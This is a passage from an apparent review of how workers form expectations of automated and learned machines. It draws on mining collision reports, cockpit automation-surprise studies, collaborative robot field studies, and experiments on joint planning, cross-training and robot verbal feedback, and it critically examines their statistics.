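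Five years later, Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, drew together this work and several later studies. They found that crews generally discover a misunderstanding from the aircraft's movement rather than from the displays, which may leave too little time to recover. The risk is greatest when the system acts without an immediately preceding instruction, users have gaps in their mental models, and the system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. A learned controller that runs continuously acts without such instructions, and its operators probably have gaps in their mental models. Of the three conditions, weak feedback is the easiest for a plant to address.

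Most surprises do no harm. Woods and Sarter attribute this to crews' skill and to the number of things that have to go wrong together, such as fatigue, poor cockpit coordination and a situation that training did not cover. The surprises that lead to accidents are therefore an unusual sample, and the same misunderstanding may have occurred many times without causing harm or being recorded.

### Driverless vehicles in mines

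At Wilpinjong, a coal mine in New South Wales, up to four driverless bulldozers push away the rock above the coal, each in its own strip of ground, called a slot. An operator in a trailer plans the push and carries out the first one by remote control. The dozer then repeats it, reversing to the back of the slot after each push, and can make 12 passes before the operator has to reconnect. It follows a programmed mission to GPS coordinates, so the automation is hand-coded.

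On 27 May 2019, one of these dozers reversed into an occupied excavator. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019) describes the events leading up to the collision. After a meal break, the excavator operator discussed the afternoon's work with the trainee running the dozers and the trainee's instructor, but none of them mentioned where each dozer was. He believed that all the dozers had moved to the southern end during his break, but one was still working further north, in slot 16. He was clearing loose rock from the wall behind the slots, on the other side of a bank of earth. Piled-up material hid the dozer from his view, and when he passed the end of the bank, he entered slot 16.

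The trainee could not see the danger either. The main screen in the trailer showed four camera views from whichever dozer the operator had selected, with two smaller views from each of the others. The trainee was watching a different dozer, then switched to another to find a fault. Staff had not reset the cameras meant to give an overview of the area. The excavator did not appear on the map because it lacked the dozers' positioning system and a damaged sensor had disabled its other tracking system.

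The dozer's control system had no information about the excavator. The dozer pushed the excavator about 1.5 metres sideways into the wall and kept reversing towards its programmed coordinates, hitting the excavator several more times. It stopped only after its tracks had slipped for five seconds, about 14 seconds after the first contact. The excavator operator tried to call for help, but the radio channel was too busy. He was not hurt.

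The man's mental model of how a dozer works may have been good. He was wrong about where one of them was, which is a failure of perception in Endsley's terms, and explaining the dozer's policy would not have corrected it. The collision also happened because the dozer's controller had no variable representing him.

The mine dealt mainly with the controller's side. It fitted the excavator with a system that alerts when a dozer comes within 25 metres and stops the dozer at 20. Everyone who enters the area must now carry a device that can stop all the dozers within 400 metres, and manually operated machines must stay at least two slots away from a working dozer. These measures protect an excavator operator who still doesn't know what the dozers are doing. Other measures help people know what is happening, including a dedicated screen for the overview camera and a point on the access ramp where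 drivers and the dozer operator must talk whenever equipment enters or leaves.

A near miss in Western Australia is closer to a case of staff misreading a machine's mode. WorkSafe WA, the state's workplace safety regulator, reports that two autonomous haul trucks stopped after a communications trailer failed (*Significant Incident Report No. 286*, 2021). Staff concluded that the trucks had lost contact with the network and could not resume, so they sent two operators to board them and drive them away. But the trucks were still in contact. They had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost contact, and the control system keeps autonomous trucks out of a "safety bubble" around such vehicles. The trucks were in "exception" mode, from which they could restart, and not in the suspended mode that makes them safe to approach.

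Meanwhile, staff were deactivating the vehicles in the area. When they deactivated the last one that had lost contact, its bubble disappeared and the trucks resumed their previous command. Each truck sounded its horn twice and drove forward. One operator got into the cab and took control, and the other moved clear as the second truck went past.

The truck could have stopped because it had no connection or because it was waiting for a bubble to clear, and the operators could not tell which by watching it. A colleague's action then determined which explanation was right, much as a colleague could set the locked conveyor robot moving by pressing the reset button. The trucks had lights that indicated their mode, but the operators did not observe them. WorkSafe WA also lists a lack of understanding of the modes among the contributory causes, and suggests that earlier communication faults may have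 made staff less alert to the hazard. Its required actions include boarding procedures based on safe states that people can recognise in the field, proper training and assessment, and considering whether to move stopped trucks by remote control. The regulator does not say whether engineers had trained any part of the trucks' software from data, but the stop and the restart both followed fixed conditions.

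A similar restart led to a collision in Queensland. Australia's Mining Monthly reports that communications came back while an excavator operator was returning to the cab, and an autonomous truck that had been waiting in position began to reverse towards the excavator. The operator could not move the boom out of the way in time. Nobody was hurt, and the state's mines inspectorate advised mines to review their start-up procedures after communications outages. People seem to assume that a machine has finished its job when it stops for a long time, but it may still be waiting for a condition to clear.

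A system that let the driver of a water cart monitor an autonomous truck's path did not prevent the two vehicles from colliding during a night shift at another mine. According to WorkSafe WA's *Collision between an autonomous haul truck and manned water cart*, a control room operator had directed the truck to turn right at an intersection and loop round to an excavator. The intersection existed in the control system, but nobody had marked it on the ground. The cart's driver, coming the other way, was not fully aware of the truck's intended route and did not expect it to turn. The truck was travelling at about 40 km/h and could not stop in time after it detected the cart. The driver had minor injuries. This accident did not require a learned rule either, since the truck was following a route that someone had assigned to it.

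A manufacturer could offer a display like the one in the water cart to meet the European duty to tell operators what a machine is going to do. But a driver at night has to watch the road as well as the screen, and may assume that nothing will turn where the road is unmarked. WorkSafe WA treats the missing markings and the failure to communicate the new route as a direct cause, and the driver's incomplete awareness as a contributory one. This ranking seems right, because marking the intersection would have warned every driver, including any whose screen was broken.

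Investigations like these describe a sequence of events well but explain its causes less well. The Wilpinjong team concluded that the collision happened because the excavator entered the dozer's slot, and then listed 19 contributing factors, from an incomplete conversation to the mine's earlier decision that collision avoidance for the excavator was not reasonably practicable. Changing any one of several factors might have prevented the accident, and a single case cannot show which matters most elsewhere. The team also included representatives of the mine operator, along with workers and the regulator. Woods and Sarter warn about hindsight, because reviewers who know how an event ended can easily see which information mattered and then wonder how anyone could have missed it.

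Accounts from people on the site can help test an official explanation. Pascoe (2020), in *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site*, compared the causes of incidents at one mine with the accounts of mineworkers who dealt with the trucks. Pascoe describes the thesis as the first evaluation of its kind.

### Workers beside a collaborative robot

Factory workers can stand much closer to a collaborative robot than miners can to a haul truck. *Robots as a Place for Socializing* (2022), a study of social activity around collaborative robots in manufacturing companies, notes that these robots move more slowly and with less force than conventional industrial robots, so companies can often remove the barriers around them. Without barriers, workers depend more on knowing where the arm will go.

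*The Social Impact of a Robot Co-Worker in Industrial Settings* (Sauppé and Mutlu, 2015) examines how workers at three US plants got on with Baxter, a two-armed robot with a screen for a face. At a plastics firm with about 40 employees, Baxter moved stacks of medical cups from a conveyor to a bagging machine. At a maker of electrical components with about 50, it placed plastic tubes in a machine that filled them with silicone. At the third plant, a large furniture company had taken its robot off the line to retrain it for packing hardware. The firms had owned their robots for only four to eight months.

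Sauppé spent seven days at the plants in all, observing work at the first two and relying on interviews for the retraining at the third. The researchers interviewed six managers, eight maintenance workers and three operators for about 27 minutes each. They coded their notes and transcripts for recurring themes, and a second researcher coded a tenth of the material to check for agreement.

Baxter's behaviour at these plants was mostly programmed. Maintenance staff set up its tasks through a visual interface, and "retraining" meant preparing it for a new task, not fitting a network to fresh data. The staff had hoped that the robot would sense and adapt to its surroundings. When it could not do so quickly and reliably, they fixed the positions of everything around it, which probably made the robot easier to predict. A plant that buys a learned controller for its ability to cope with variation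 would have to give up some of that regularity.

The operators relied most on sound, though no engineer had designed the sounds as signals. They had their own work to watch, and many could not see the robot from where they stood, so they learned the rhythm of its normal cycle. Silence could mean that the whole cell had shut down, and one operator compared the robot to a child who has been quiet for too long. The noise of parts landing in the wrong place suggested that one machine had stopped while the robot was still running.

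Baxter's designers had deliberately provided another cue, a pair of eyes on its screen that followed the path of its arms. Staff said the eyes helped them anticipate where the hands would move. A manager thought they were especially useful to new employees, who did not yet know what the robot would do next. The screen also showed a confused face when the robot was having trouble, a sad one when it had abandoned a task, and a surprised one when a person entered its workspace. People could read these expressions from across the floor, where they could not otherwise tell how the task was going.

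These are reports of what people found helpful. Sauppé and Mutlu did not test whether anyone could predict the robot's next movement, and three operators would have been too few to estimate a success rate reliably. The robot's eyes may also mislead people. They were only a picture, with no cameras behind them, but one maintenance worker said they made the robot seem smart, as if it knew what it was doing. Someone who believes the robot can see wherever its eyes point may expect it to notice a hand that it cannot detect. The researchers warn that social features can create false expectations and put workers at risk.

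Both kinds of cue depend on regular behaviour. Designers can make a robot's eyes move ahead of its arm when the program contains the arm's path, but a learned policy that chooses a new action many times a second may have no such path. Designers would then have to add a second program to forecast the policy's actions, and the eyes would be wrong whenever the forecast was. Sound would still work, but operators would have to relearn the rhythm if retraining changed it.

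People at the same plant also had different mental models of the robot. Maintenance staff and managers regarded it as equipment. The operators called it a friend or work partner, and one suspected that it was beeping on purpose to annoy her when her back was turned, a belief that may have changed how she predicted its behavior. When the cell stopped, neither group usually had enough information to tell why. Maintenance workers wanted the robot to report what was wrong or how to fix it, which is closer to a diagnosis than to a description of its policy.

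### Interviews and surveys of industrial staff

Managers and operators can understand the same robot differently, and researchers and practitioners may also mean different things by the words they use about it. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo, 2026), a survey of research on adapting factories to their workers, cites evidence of this from Clemmensen and colleagues, who reviewed 60 papers on computer-controlled machinery with people in the loop and interviewed industrial experts. They found systematic differences between how the academic literature treats trust, oversight and control and how the experts experience them. Pereira and colleagues take this as a sign that theory is well ahead of field testing.

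Researchers and operators may understand "control" differently, which could distort a study without anyone noticing. A researcher might say that an operator has control because there is a stop button within reach. The operator might disagree if every stop loses an hour's production and they have to justify it to a supervisor. Both could tick "I can override the system" on a questionnaire and mean different things. An interviewer would do better to ask when the operator last pressed the button and what happened next.

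Pereira and colleagues also describe a learned model in a real workplace, although it predicted fatigue and did not control machinery. Mohapatra and colleagues fitted 43 manufacturing workers with wearable sensors and trained a model to estimate their fatigue. A dashboard showed physiological signs and a fatigue score in nearly real time. The researchers could also report which inputs mattered most to the model, including maximum heart rate and how fast the chest was rotating. Pereira and colleagues object that a worker or scheduler cannot learn what to do from this information. They would prefer an instruction, such as to lower the bench by a stated amount to reduce overhead reaching. The model's accuracy also dropped significantly when the researchers applied it to demographic groups outside its training data, so its scores could be less reliable for some workers than for others.

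Published research may give a poor picture of what plants use. Pereira and colleagues found no publicly documented and validated industrial system that adjusts work schedules to live measurements of workers and takes the workers' feedback into account. But they searched only peer-reviewed literature and excluded proprietary systems, so a company could be using such a system without appearing in their survey. Published research may also give a poor picture of learned controllers, because a plant has little reason to publish an account of how its staff misread one and may have commercial reasons not to.

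First-hand accounts from data centres, chemical plants or warehouses that run learned controllers would be more direct evidence than studies of 1990s cockpits. Useful accounts would describe what surprised the staff, what limits they placed on the controller and what its screens showed them. A vendor's account would need independent confirmation, preferably from the operators, because a vendor can measure the energy a controller saves without knowing how often the night shift switches it off.

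Even a careful interviewer will miss surprises that people have forgotten, explained away or never noticed. An operator who expects an arm to pick a part and looks up only after it has finished will have nothing to report, even if the arm took an unexpected route. A plant could catch more of these cases by asking operators for predictions at random moments. If 20 operators each predict the controller's next action once per shift for 20 shifts, the plant will have 400 predictions to compare with the recorded actions. If the predictions are independent and the true mismatch rate is 4%, the estimated rate will usually fall between 2% and 6%. A dangerous movement that occurs once in a million decisions would almost certainly not appear among the 400, so the plant would still need incident reports.

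## Experiments on collaborative planning

Before the collision at Wilpinjong, three people discussed the afternoon's work without mentioning where each dozer was. Researchers who study collaborative planning try to settle such matters before anyone is surprised. A person and a machine can agree on who does each step of a joint plan. They can practise the task and swap roles, so that the person experiences the machine's part. When a plan fails, they can work out together which of them had the situation wrong and repair the plan, which may prevent further surprises.

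### Joint plans

In a joint plan for the press, the operator might refill the bin, the arm might load the press, and the operator might then clear away the finished parts. An operator who knows this plan can expect the arm to stay out of the bin during a refill. The plan does not specify which blank the arm will pick or whether it will nudge the bin first, so the operator cannot use it to predict the arm's movements within a step.

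If assignments are fixed and somebody is late, the planner may need tens or even hundreds of seconds to produce a new plan. *Improved Human-Robot Team Performance Using Chaski, A Human-Inspired Plan Execution System* (Shah, Wiken and colleagues, 2011) describes a planner that leaves assignments open until just before each step. Engineers give Chaski the steps, their order, the deadlines, and how long each team member needs for each step. Before the work starts, Chaski computes the assignments and timings that can meet the deadlines and stores them compactly. During the work it only has to look up the remaining options, giving priority to those that keep the person from waiting. In 89% of moderately sized test plans it responded within 250 milliseconds, about as fast as a person reacts.

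Shah and colleagues tested Chaski with 16 people from the Boston area and Nexi, a wheeled robot with two arms. Each person assembled three structures from building blocks, and either partner could fetch the bags of blocks. Eight people told the robot which bag to bring each time, while Chaski chose for the other eight. In both groups, the person and the robot announced when they started and finished each step. On average, the people who gave orders spent 44 seconds per trial watching the robot with nothing to do, while those who worked with Chaski spent about 6 seconds. That is 85% less, but a trial lasted 11 to 15 minutes, so the time saved was only about 5% of the total. The Chaski teams also finished sooner, but with only eight people in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

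Chaski's effect on people's expectations is less clear. A person who has just told the robot to bring the blue squares knows what it will do next, so the group that gave commands probably predicted the robot's actions better, even though it waited longer. One participant in the Chaski group wrote that the robot "knew what materials I needed, and in what order". The participant was praising the robot's model of the person, but may not have known which bag it would bring next. The Chaski group did agree more strongly that the robot was trustworthy, but this was one of 17 statements the researchers tested. With 17 independent tests and no real effects, there would be a 58% chance of at least one result below the usual 5% significance threshold.

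Engineers wrote Chaski's plan and time limits by hand, so it is not a learned controller. It also required anyone who announced a step to finish it, which would be impractical in a plant where people break off to clear a jam.

A joint plan also assumes that people know how to do their own steps. Milliez and colleagues (2016), in *Using human knowledge awareness to adapt collaborative plan generation, explanation and monitoring*, describe a robot that records what its partner knows about each task and adapts the plan, its explanations and its monitoring to that knowledge. Their planner represents the work as a tree of tasks that branch into smaller ones. Such a robot could explain each branch of "change the die" to someone who has never loaded the press, but give an experienced operator only the name of the task. They ran a comparative study of how users perceived the system and how much it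 improved the interaction. The explanations cover the current plan and are not meant to deal with unexpected events.

People's knowledge also goes out of date during the work. Favier, Shekhar and Alami (2022), in *Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks*, give the example of a robot and a person cooking pasta. If the robot adds salt while the person is in another room, the person may come back and add it again. Their planner predicts what the person will have seen at each point and branches on the choices the person might make. It inserts a correcting message only where a false belief would disrupt the task. At the press, the arm would report that it had moved a guide only if the operator had been away and was about to use the guide. Someone has to write down both partners' tasks, abilities and starting beliefs, and the method assumes that the partners take turns to act.

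### Practice with exchanged roles

Human teams often prepare by cross-training, in which members learn one another's jobs. Studies suggest that swapping jobs improves team performance more than hearing about a colleague's job or watching it. Nikolaidis and Shah (2013), in *Human-Robot Cross-Training*, adapted cross-training to a person and an industrial robot arm named Abbie. The person placed screws in three positions and the robot drilled them. Some people prefer to place all the screws before the robot drills any, and others prefer the robot to drill each screw while they place the next.

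The robot's controller was learned but far simpler than a neural network. It consisted of a table of states and actions, a reward function R(s, a) and a set of probabilities T(s, a, s′). Each probability is the chance that the state will change from s to s′ when the robot takes action a. The person's choices were the only source of uncertainty, so T served as the robot's model of the person's role. The policy calculated from R and T was the robot's own role.

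Training took place in a simulator, where the participant controlled a virtual robot that worked opposite a virtual Abbie. In each round they did the task twice. First the participant placed screws and Abbie drilled according to its current policy, while the program counted what the participant did in each state and updated T. Suppose the counts start at one for placing the next screw and one for waiting, which gives each action a probability of 50%. If the participant then places the next screw in all of the next three rounds, the probability of that action rises to (1 + 3)/(2 + 3) = 80%.

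Then they switched. The person drilled, and the robot placed screws by drawing from the probabilities in T, so it imitated what it had recorded of that person. For every drilling action a that the person took in a state s, the program applied

R(s, a) ← R(s, a) + r,

where r is a fixed bonus large enough to change the policy. If waiting had a reward of 1 and drilling a reward of 0, a single demonstration with r = 2 would put drilling ahead, leaving aside later rewards. At the end of the round the program calculated a new policy from the updated R and T.

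This procedure rewards the actions people choose, whether or not those actions work. An operator at the press who swapped roles with the arm might pick overlapping blanks straight away, and a bonus of 2 would be enough to make the arm do the same, even though this can cause jams. Drilling screws in a different order causes no such harm, so it is a convenient task for the method.

All 36 participants came from MIT, and the researchers randomly assigned them to cross-training or a comparison condition. In the comparison condition, the person always placed screws and rated each of the robot's actions as good (+r), neutral (0) or bad (−r). Sarsa(λ), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned from these ratings. Before training, the participants described how they liked to do the task, and the researchers deliberately started the robot with a clearly different policy.

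After training, each participant chose what the robot should do in each state of the workbench, based on their training with the robot. Nikolaidis and Shah measured the similarity of the participant's and robot's mental models as the share of drilling actions on which the participant's choice matched the robot's policy. In this task, which had three screws to drill, the share averaged 0.96 after cross-training and 0.75 after rating.

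They also measured how uncertain the robot was about the person's next action, using the entropy rate

H = −Σ μ(s) Σ T(s, π(s), s′) log T(s, π(s), s′),

where μ(s) is the long-run share of time spent in state s, π(s) is the robot action that the person preferred there, and the inner sum runs over the possible next states. H is zero if the person always does the same thing in each state. In the example above, where the probability of placing the next screw rises from 50% to 80%, the entropy for that state falls from 1 bit to 0.72. Among the 28 participants who kept the same preference throughout, the uncertainty fell significantly further with cross-training than with rating (p = 0.04).

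All participants then wore a glove tracked by a motion capture system and did the task with the real robot. An analyst who did not know which group each participant was in took the times from the videos. The times cover only the 20 people who preferred to place one screw while the robot drilled another, because they depend heavily on the chosen method.

| Measure | Cross-training | Rating |
|---|---|---|
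| Person and robot moving at the same time | 5.44 s | 3.18 s |
| Person waiting for the robot | 7.19 s | 10.17 s |
| Robot waiting for the person | 4.61 s | 9.22 s |
| "I trusted Abbie to do the right thing at the right time" (1 to 5, all participants) | 3.84 | 2.82 |

All four differences are statistically significant. Nikolaidis and Shah describe the second as a 41% decrease in the person's waiting time, but their averages give a decrease of 29%, and 41% is how much longer the rating group waited than the other group.

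None of these measures counts correct predictions. Participants chose the action they preferred, so a similarity of 0.96 does not mean that they would have mispredicted 4% of the robot's actions. The entropy rate describes the robot's uncertainty about the person, whereas the operator's problem is predicting the robot. The best evidence about people's expectations comes from how they behaved beside the real arm. Some waited because they were unsure what it would do next, though others waited because it had not learned their preference. Some people in the rating group also stood back while it moved.

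The comparison also does not show that swapping roles caused the improvement. A person who drills a screw shows the robot the right action, whereas a "bad" rating rules out only one wrong action. If the robot can drill any of three screws or wait, it could need three bad ratings to learn what one demonstration shows. The cross-trained robot may therefore simply have had better data. To find out what people learn from swapping roles, an experimenter could fix the robot's policy, let half the participants swap roles with it, and then ask all of them to predict its actions. These conditions would resemble those in a plant that buys a finished controller, where the operators would have to do all the adapting.

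Among the cross-trained participants, the final entropy rate differed significantly between those who had changed their preference during training and those who had not. In *Improved human–robot team performance through cross-training*, Nikolaidis, Lasota and colleagues (2015) also discuss using the measure to assess human errors during the work. On a production line, though, a change in the entropy rate could also mean that a colleague had taken over or that the operator had found a better method.

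### Robots that share a model with each other

Researchers also use the phrase "shared mental model" for a model that only the machines share. In *Toward Genuine Robot Teammates* (Gervits, Thurston and colleagues, 2020), participants stood in a virtual reality room that simulated a spacecraft with three wings. Each participant marked rocks on a map while two simulated robots repaired damaged tubes, which the participant first had to switch off. In one condition the robots used a single store of knowledge, so each could access the other's location and the list of tubes it had repaired. In the other condition each robot had its own store, and the participant could relay information by speaking to them. The robots followed the same hand-written rules in both conditions.

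Teams with the common store repaired 54% of the damaged tubes, compared with 35% for teams without it, and their participants marked the map more accurately (81% versus 63%). Without the store, the robots often ended up in the same wing, and people were generally too busy to tell one robot what the other was doing. These results cover 26 people, 13 in each condition. Gervits and colleagues excluded ten others, eight of them because their results were so poor that they seemed not to have followed the instructions. Excluding those eight could have changed the size of the difference if more of them came from one condition than the other.

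The store did not represent what the person knew or wanted. Participants rated their awareness of the situation almost the same in both conditions, at 5.59 with the common store and 5.73 without it. Managers of a plant with several arms should probably let the arms exchange information in this way, since an operator who asks one arm for the state of the cell will get a fuller answer. They should not expect the operator to become better at predicting what the arms will do.

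### Repairing a plan together

In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026) let the user and the robot correct each other. The robot is a wheelchair-mounted arm for people with severe motor impairments. The user steers the arm with a joystick, and the robot offers to complete actions such as grasping a mug. When it does not offer an action the user expects, the user can ask why.

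A large language model identifies the action and the object in the question and compares them with the robot's records in a fixed order. It checks whether the robot has an entry for that kind of object, whether the action is available, whether the camera has located the object, and whether a condition for the action is missing. If none of these explains the problem, the robot says it has not been trained for the action. The user can accept the explanation or contradict it. If the robot says it cannot open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can say that it is closed, and the program overwrites the entry. If the camera has missed an object, the program may suggest moving the wheelchair to get a better view, or add the object to the robot's records. Users cannot teach the robot an entirely new object or skill in this way.

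No users took part in the evaluation. The experimenters operated the real robot through two sequences of household tasks, and it answered all their questions correctly. They then ran 40 recorded situations three times each on a simulated copy. The explanations were correct in every case where the robot had not located an object, but in only 79% of the cases where a condition was missing. Suggestions for recovery were correct 78% of the time. One of the researchers and the language model itself graded the answers, and their grades agreed closely. A model given the camera image but not the robot's records did considerably worse on every test.

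Some of the errors came from misread names. The robot's records listed a kitchen cabinet under its IKEA product name, "bagganas", and the language model sometimes took it for a bag. After the researchers added a short dictionary of unusual terms, explanations of missing conditions were correct 92% of the time. A factory has many more such names, from part numbers to nicknames for machines, so somebody would have to write and maintain a much longer dictionary.

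The procedure would suit the conveyor robot when its feed sensor fails. The operator would ask why it was not inspecting the part in front of it, and the robot would answer that the feed was off. Seeing the belt move, the operator would know that the sensor was wrong. This exchange would reveal both the rule and the controller's reading of the signal. But the operator has to ask, and on a noisy line with parts going past, a spoken conversation may take too long.

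Letting people overwrite the robot's records is riskier in a factory than in a kitchen. If the feed is off because a colleague is clearing a jam out of sight, an operator who tells the robot the feed is on could set the arm moving towards that colleague. A plant could let operators correct the name or position of a part but require a physical check before anyone changes an entry that affects safety. The method also needs a written list of conditions for each action, so engineers could use it for the hand-written layer around a network but not directly for the network.

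### Time, shift changes and fast policies

Practice takes time away from production, but Nikolaidis and Shah could not measure training times reliably because participants kept stopping to talk to the experimenters. Cross-training seemed to take slightly longer than rating. Participants who cross-trained later waited about 3 seconds less per run of three screws, so it would take about 300 runs, or five hours at one run a minute, to recover the time spent on a 15-minute practice session. This is only a rough guide, because the saving is relative to people who had trained the robot by rating it. Still, practice seems worth the time where the same person repeats a short task all day, and much less so in a workshop that changes products every hour.

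A larger problem is that a practice session covers little of the task. Each of the three screw positions can be empty, filled or drilled, which gives 3³ = 27 states of the workbench. A single run passes through at most seven of them, and someone who always works in the same order sees the same seven each time. With ten positions there are 59,049 states, and a run covers at most 21. Practice therefore aligns expectations about the normal sequence, which operators would soon have learned by watching. To prepare people for surprises, a trainer would have to start some runs from awkward states, such as a crooked screw or one that is already drilled.

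When the crew changes, the next operator inherits a robot that has adapted to someone else. Nikolaidis and Shah acknowledge that a robot tuned to one worker's preferences is unlikely to suit another. Their experiment is somewhat encouraging, because every participant started with a policy that conflicted with his or her preference, as a new operator might, and after three rounds of cross-training the match was nearly complete. Nikolaidis also reports in his thesis, *Computational formulation, modeling and evaluation of human-robot team training techniques*, that a learned policy remained robust as human behaviour deviated further. That robustness should keep the work going when a new operator takes over, but it does not help the operator predict what the robot will do.

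A plant could store a separate policy for each operator and load it at the start of their shift. The operator would benefit, but a maintenance worker who visits the cell on every shift would have to learn several versions of the same robot. An agreed standard sequence seems better for people who have to work beside a robot they did not train, even if nobody likes that sequence best.

The incoming operator also needs to know what has happened so far. *Human-Aware Epistemic Task Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Shekhar, Favier and Alami, 2024) presents a planner for people who leave briefly and return without having seen the robot's progress. The robot's policy can account for what the person may have missed. A shift change is harder because the new operator has seen none of the earlier work and may have heard a partly wrong account of it from a colleague.

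All these methods rely on dividing the work into steps that a person can name. A network that sends a robot arm 20 commands a second sends 1,200 in a one-minute cycle, and nobody can agree on those one by one or swap roles with the network at that speed. Engineers can add a slower layer above the network to select which part the arm handles next, and people can plan and practise with that layer. The agreement then covers the choice of part but not the path of the arm, so people would still be surprised if the arm nudged the bin or swung suddenly during a step.

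Retraining the network can also invalidate what people have agreed or practised. The operators could then repeat a short session in the simulator. They would notice a change only in the states that came up, so the engineers should start the runs from states in which the old and new networks act differently. Each operator would predict what the robot will do before watching it. Counting the correct predictions would also provide a measure that the experiments with Chaski and cross-training lack.

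## Experiments on role-based feedback

Plans and practice sessions come before the work, so they cannot cover what changes during it. With role-based feedback, the robot announces who does which step next during the work. The operator must hear and believe the message, but need not remember a plan or understand the policy.

### What a short message settles

Suppose a robot arm and an operator can both reach four parts, and the operator has no idea which one the arm will take first. A guess will be right one time in four. If the robot announces "I'll take the part on the left", the operator knows which part it will take, provided the announcement is true.

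The operator still knows very little about the policy. A rule for choosing parts has to cover every arrangement, including those with only two or three parts left. If the choice depends only on which positions are filled, there are 20,736 possible rules, and 5,184 of them fit the announcement. To find the right one, the operator would have to learn which part the robot picks in each of the 11 arrangements that offer a choice. With role-based feedback, the operator does not need to know the rule, because the robot makes a new announcement each time.

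A robot's announcement of its task also covers only part of its role. *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human–Robot Collaboration* (Lagomarsino, Merlo et al., 2025) defines a role as including both what to do and how to behave, for instance as leader or follower. "I'll take the part on the left" does not tell the operator whether the robot arm will give way if both reach for that part.

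### Three kinds of speech

In *Studying verbal feedback in human collaborations to inform robot speech production*, Aaron St. Clair and Maja Matarić (2014) ran a pilot study in which people talked to coordinate a joint task that changed as they worked. From this speech, the researchers identified three types of feedback and what a robot would need to use them correctly.

They then built an autonomous robot that planned its speech and its work together. In *How Robot Verbal Feedback Can Improve Team Performance in Human-Robot Task Collaborations* (2015), people worked with the robot one at a time on an artificial task in augmented reality, where computer images overlay the real surroundings. The approach improved both objective measures of team performance and people's ratings of the task and of the robot as a teammate.

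*Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) gives examples of the three types. The robot could announce its own step ("I'll take care of X"), assign one to the person ("you handle X"), or react to events ("Oh no" or "Great"). The first two are templates, so somebody has to list in advance what X can be. In a plant, the list has to include every part and position the robot might need to mention, under the names that operators use.

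The operator learns directly what the robot will do only from the first type of feedback. Assigning a step to the person implies that the robot will not do that step. With two parts and two partners, the operator can then work out which part the robot will take, but with five parts, the chance of guessing correctly only rises from one in five to one in four. A reaction comes too late to help with the step it refers to, but it can alert an operator who was looking elsewhere that something has gone wrong.

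To assign steps sensibly, the robot has to work out which role the person has already taken. *Role-based coordinating communication for effective human-robot task collaborations* (2013), a short outline of the method, describes a robot that infers what its partner is about to do and responds with encouragement or correction. One way to make such an inference is Bayes' rule. Suppose a conveyor has two lanes, and the robot initially thinks the operator is equally likely to be working on either. Someone working on the left lane would reach left nine times in ten, and someone working on the right lane two times in ten. When the operator reaches left, the probability that he or she has taken the left lane rises to

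(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 82%.

If the robot had planned to take that lane, it could either ask the operator to switch or take the other lane and tell the operator. Asking keeps the robot's plan but interrupts the operator, who has already started.

### Telling people what to do or why

Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues compared giving people instructions with giving them reasons. Participants worked online, through videos of a robot called HERB helping to carry a table out of a room. The robot could leave facing the door or facing the room. Facing the door was better because its forward-facing camera could then see the exit, but participants did not know this. They were told that the table was already turned slightly the other way, which made the worse option look closer. They chose a direction by clicking a button, and if the robot chose the opposite one, the table did not move.

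The robot's planner kept estimates of each person's adaptability and compliance. Adaptability is the probability that the person switches to the robot's direction after a disagreement, and compliance is the probability that they switch after a spoken command. The researchers estimated the typical range of both from earlier participants. Someone who switched at the fourth disagreement, for example, had an adaptability of one quarter.

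These estimates determine whether it is worth insisting. The planner gave the better direction a reward of 20 and the worse one 15, and each step of delay multiplied the reward by 0.9. In a simplified version where the robot can insist only once, giving way immediately is worth 15. Insisting is worth

0.9 × [20p + 15(1 − p)],

where p is the probability that the person switches. This exceeds 15 only if p is more than one third. A robot that expects to persuade 20% of people by turning the table and 90% by speaking should therefore speak. The policy came from a planner, so this was not a learned controller, although data supplied its estimates of people.

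The researchers recruited 200 people in the United States for the main experiment through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They excluded anyone who preferred the robot's direction from the start, failed an attention check or left data incomplete, leaving 151. They randomly assigned participants to a robot that only moved, one that could also give a command, or one that could also claim to know best. They tested other wordings in two follow-up studies with 52 people each.

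| What the robot could say | People who switched to its direction |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% |
| "Let's rotate the table clockwise" | 100% |
| "I think I know the best way of doing the task" | 79% |
| "I know the best way of doing the task" (follow-up) | 90% |
| "I need to be able to see the door with my forward-facing camera" (follow-up) | 94% |

The command did significantly better than both silence and "I think I know the best way". That claim did not differ significantly from silence. Removing "I think" made no significant difference, but mentioning the camera did (p = 0.024). Both follow-ups took their comparison group from the main experiment, so the researchers had not randomly assigned people between the wordings they compared.

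Nikolaidis and colleagues conclude that commands are the most effective form of communication. They have strong evidence that commands work better than a vague reason, but only weak evidence that commands work better than a concrete one, since the gap between 94% and 100% amounts to about three of the 52 people. They also cite a driving study by Koo and colleagues, in which messages such as "There is an obstacle ahead" improved driving, while messages about what the car was doing led to poor driving. Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest that a driver can check such a reason by looking at the road, whereas their own participants could not check whether the robot knew best. One participant wondered whether the robot was "programmed to oppose me".

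The results on trust are less clear than the paper's summary suggests. Participants rated the robot's trustworthiness from 1 to 5, and the ratings with commands and with silence were equivalent to within half a point. The researchers could not show the same for "I think I know the best way". They concluded from this that the robot had failed to retain people's trust, but failing to show that two averages are close does not show that one is lower.

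None of these percentages measures whether people could predict the robot's behavior. Someone who obeys "Let's rotate the table clockwise" knows which way this robot is trying to turn this table. The sentence about the camera should also help in other rooms, because the listener can infer that the robot will try to face the exit, but the experiment did not test this. A rule for the person to follow in every room would be policy dictation.

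Complete obedience also has a drawback in a plant, because operators who do whatever a robot tells them will follow a command based on a failed sensor. In the experiment, the robot's direction was the better one, and clicking the wrong button had no consequences. Nikolaidis and colleagues cite a simulated fire alarm in which people followed an emergency guide robot, even though half of them had seen it navigate badly minutes before.

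### Movement, displays and touch

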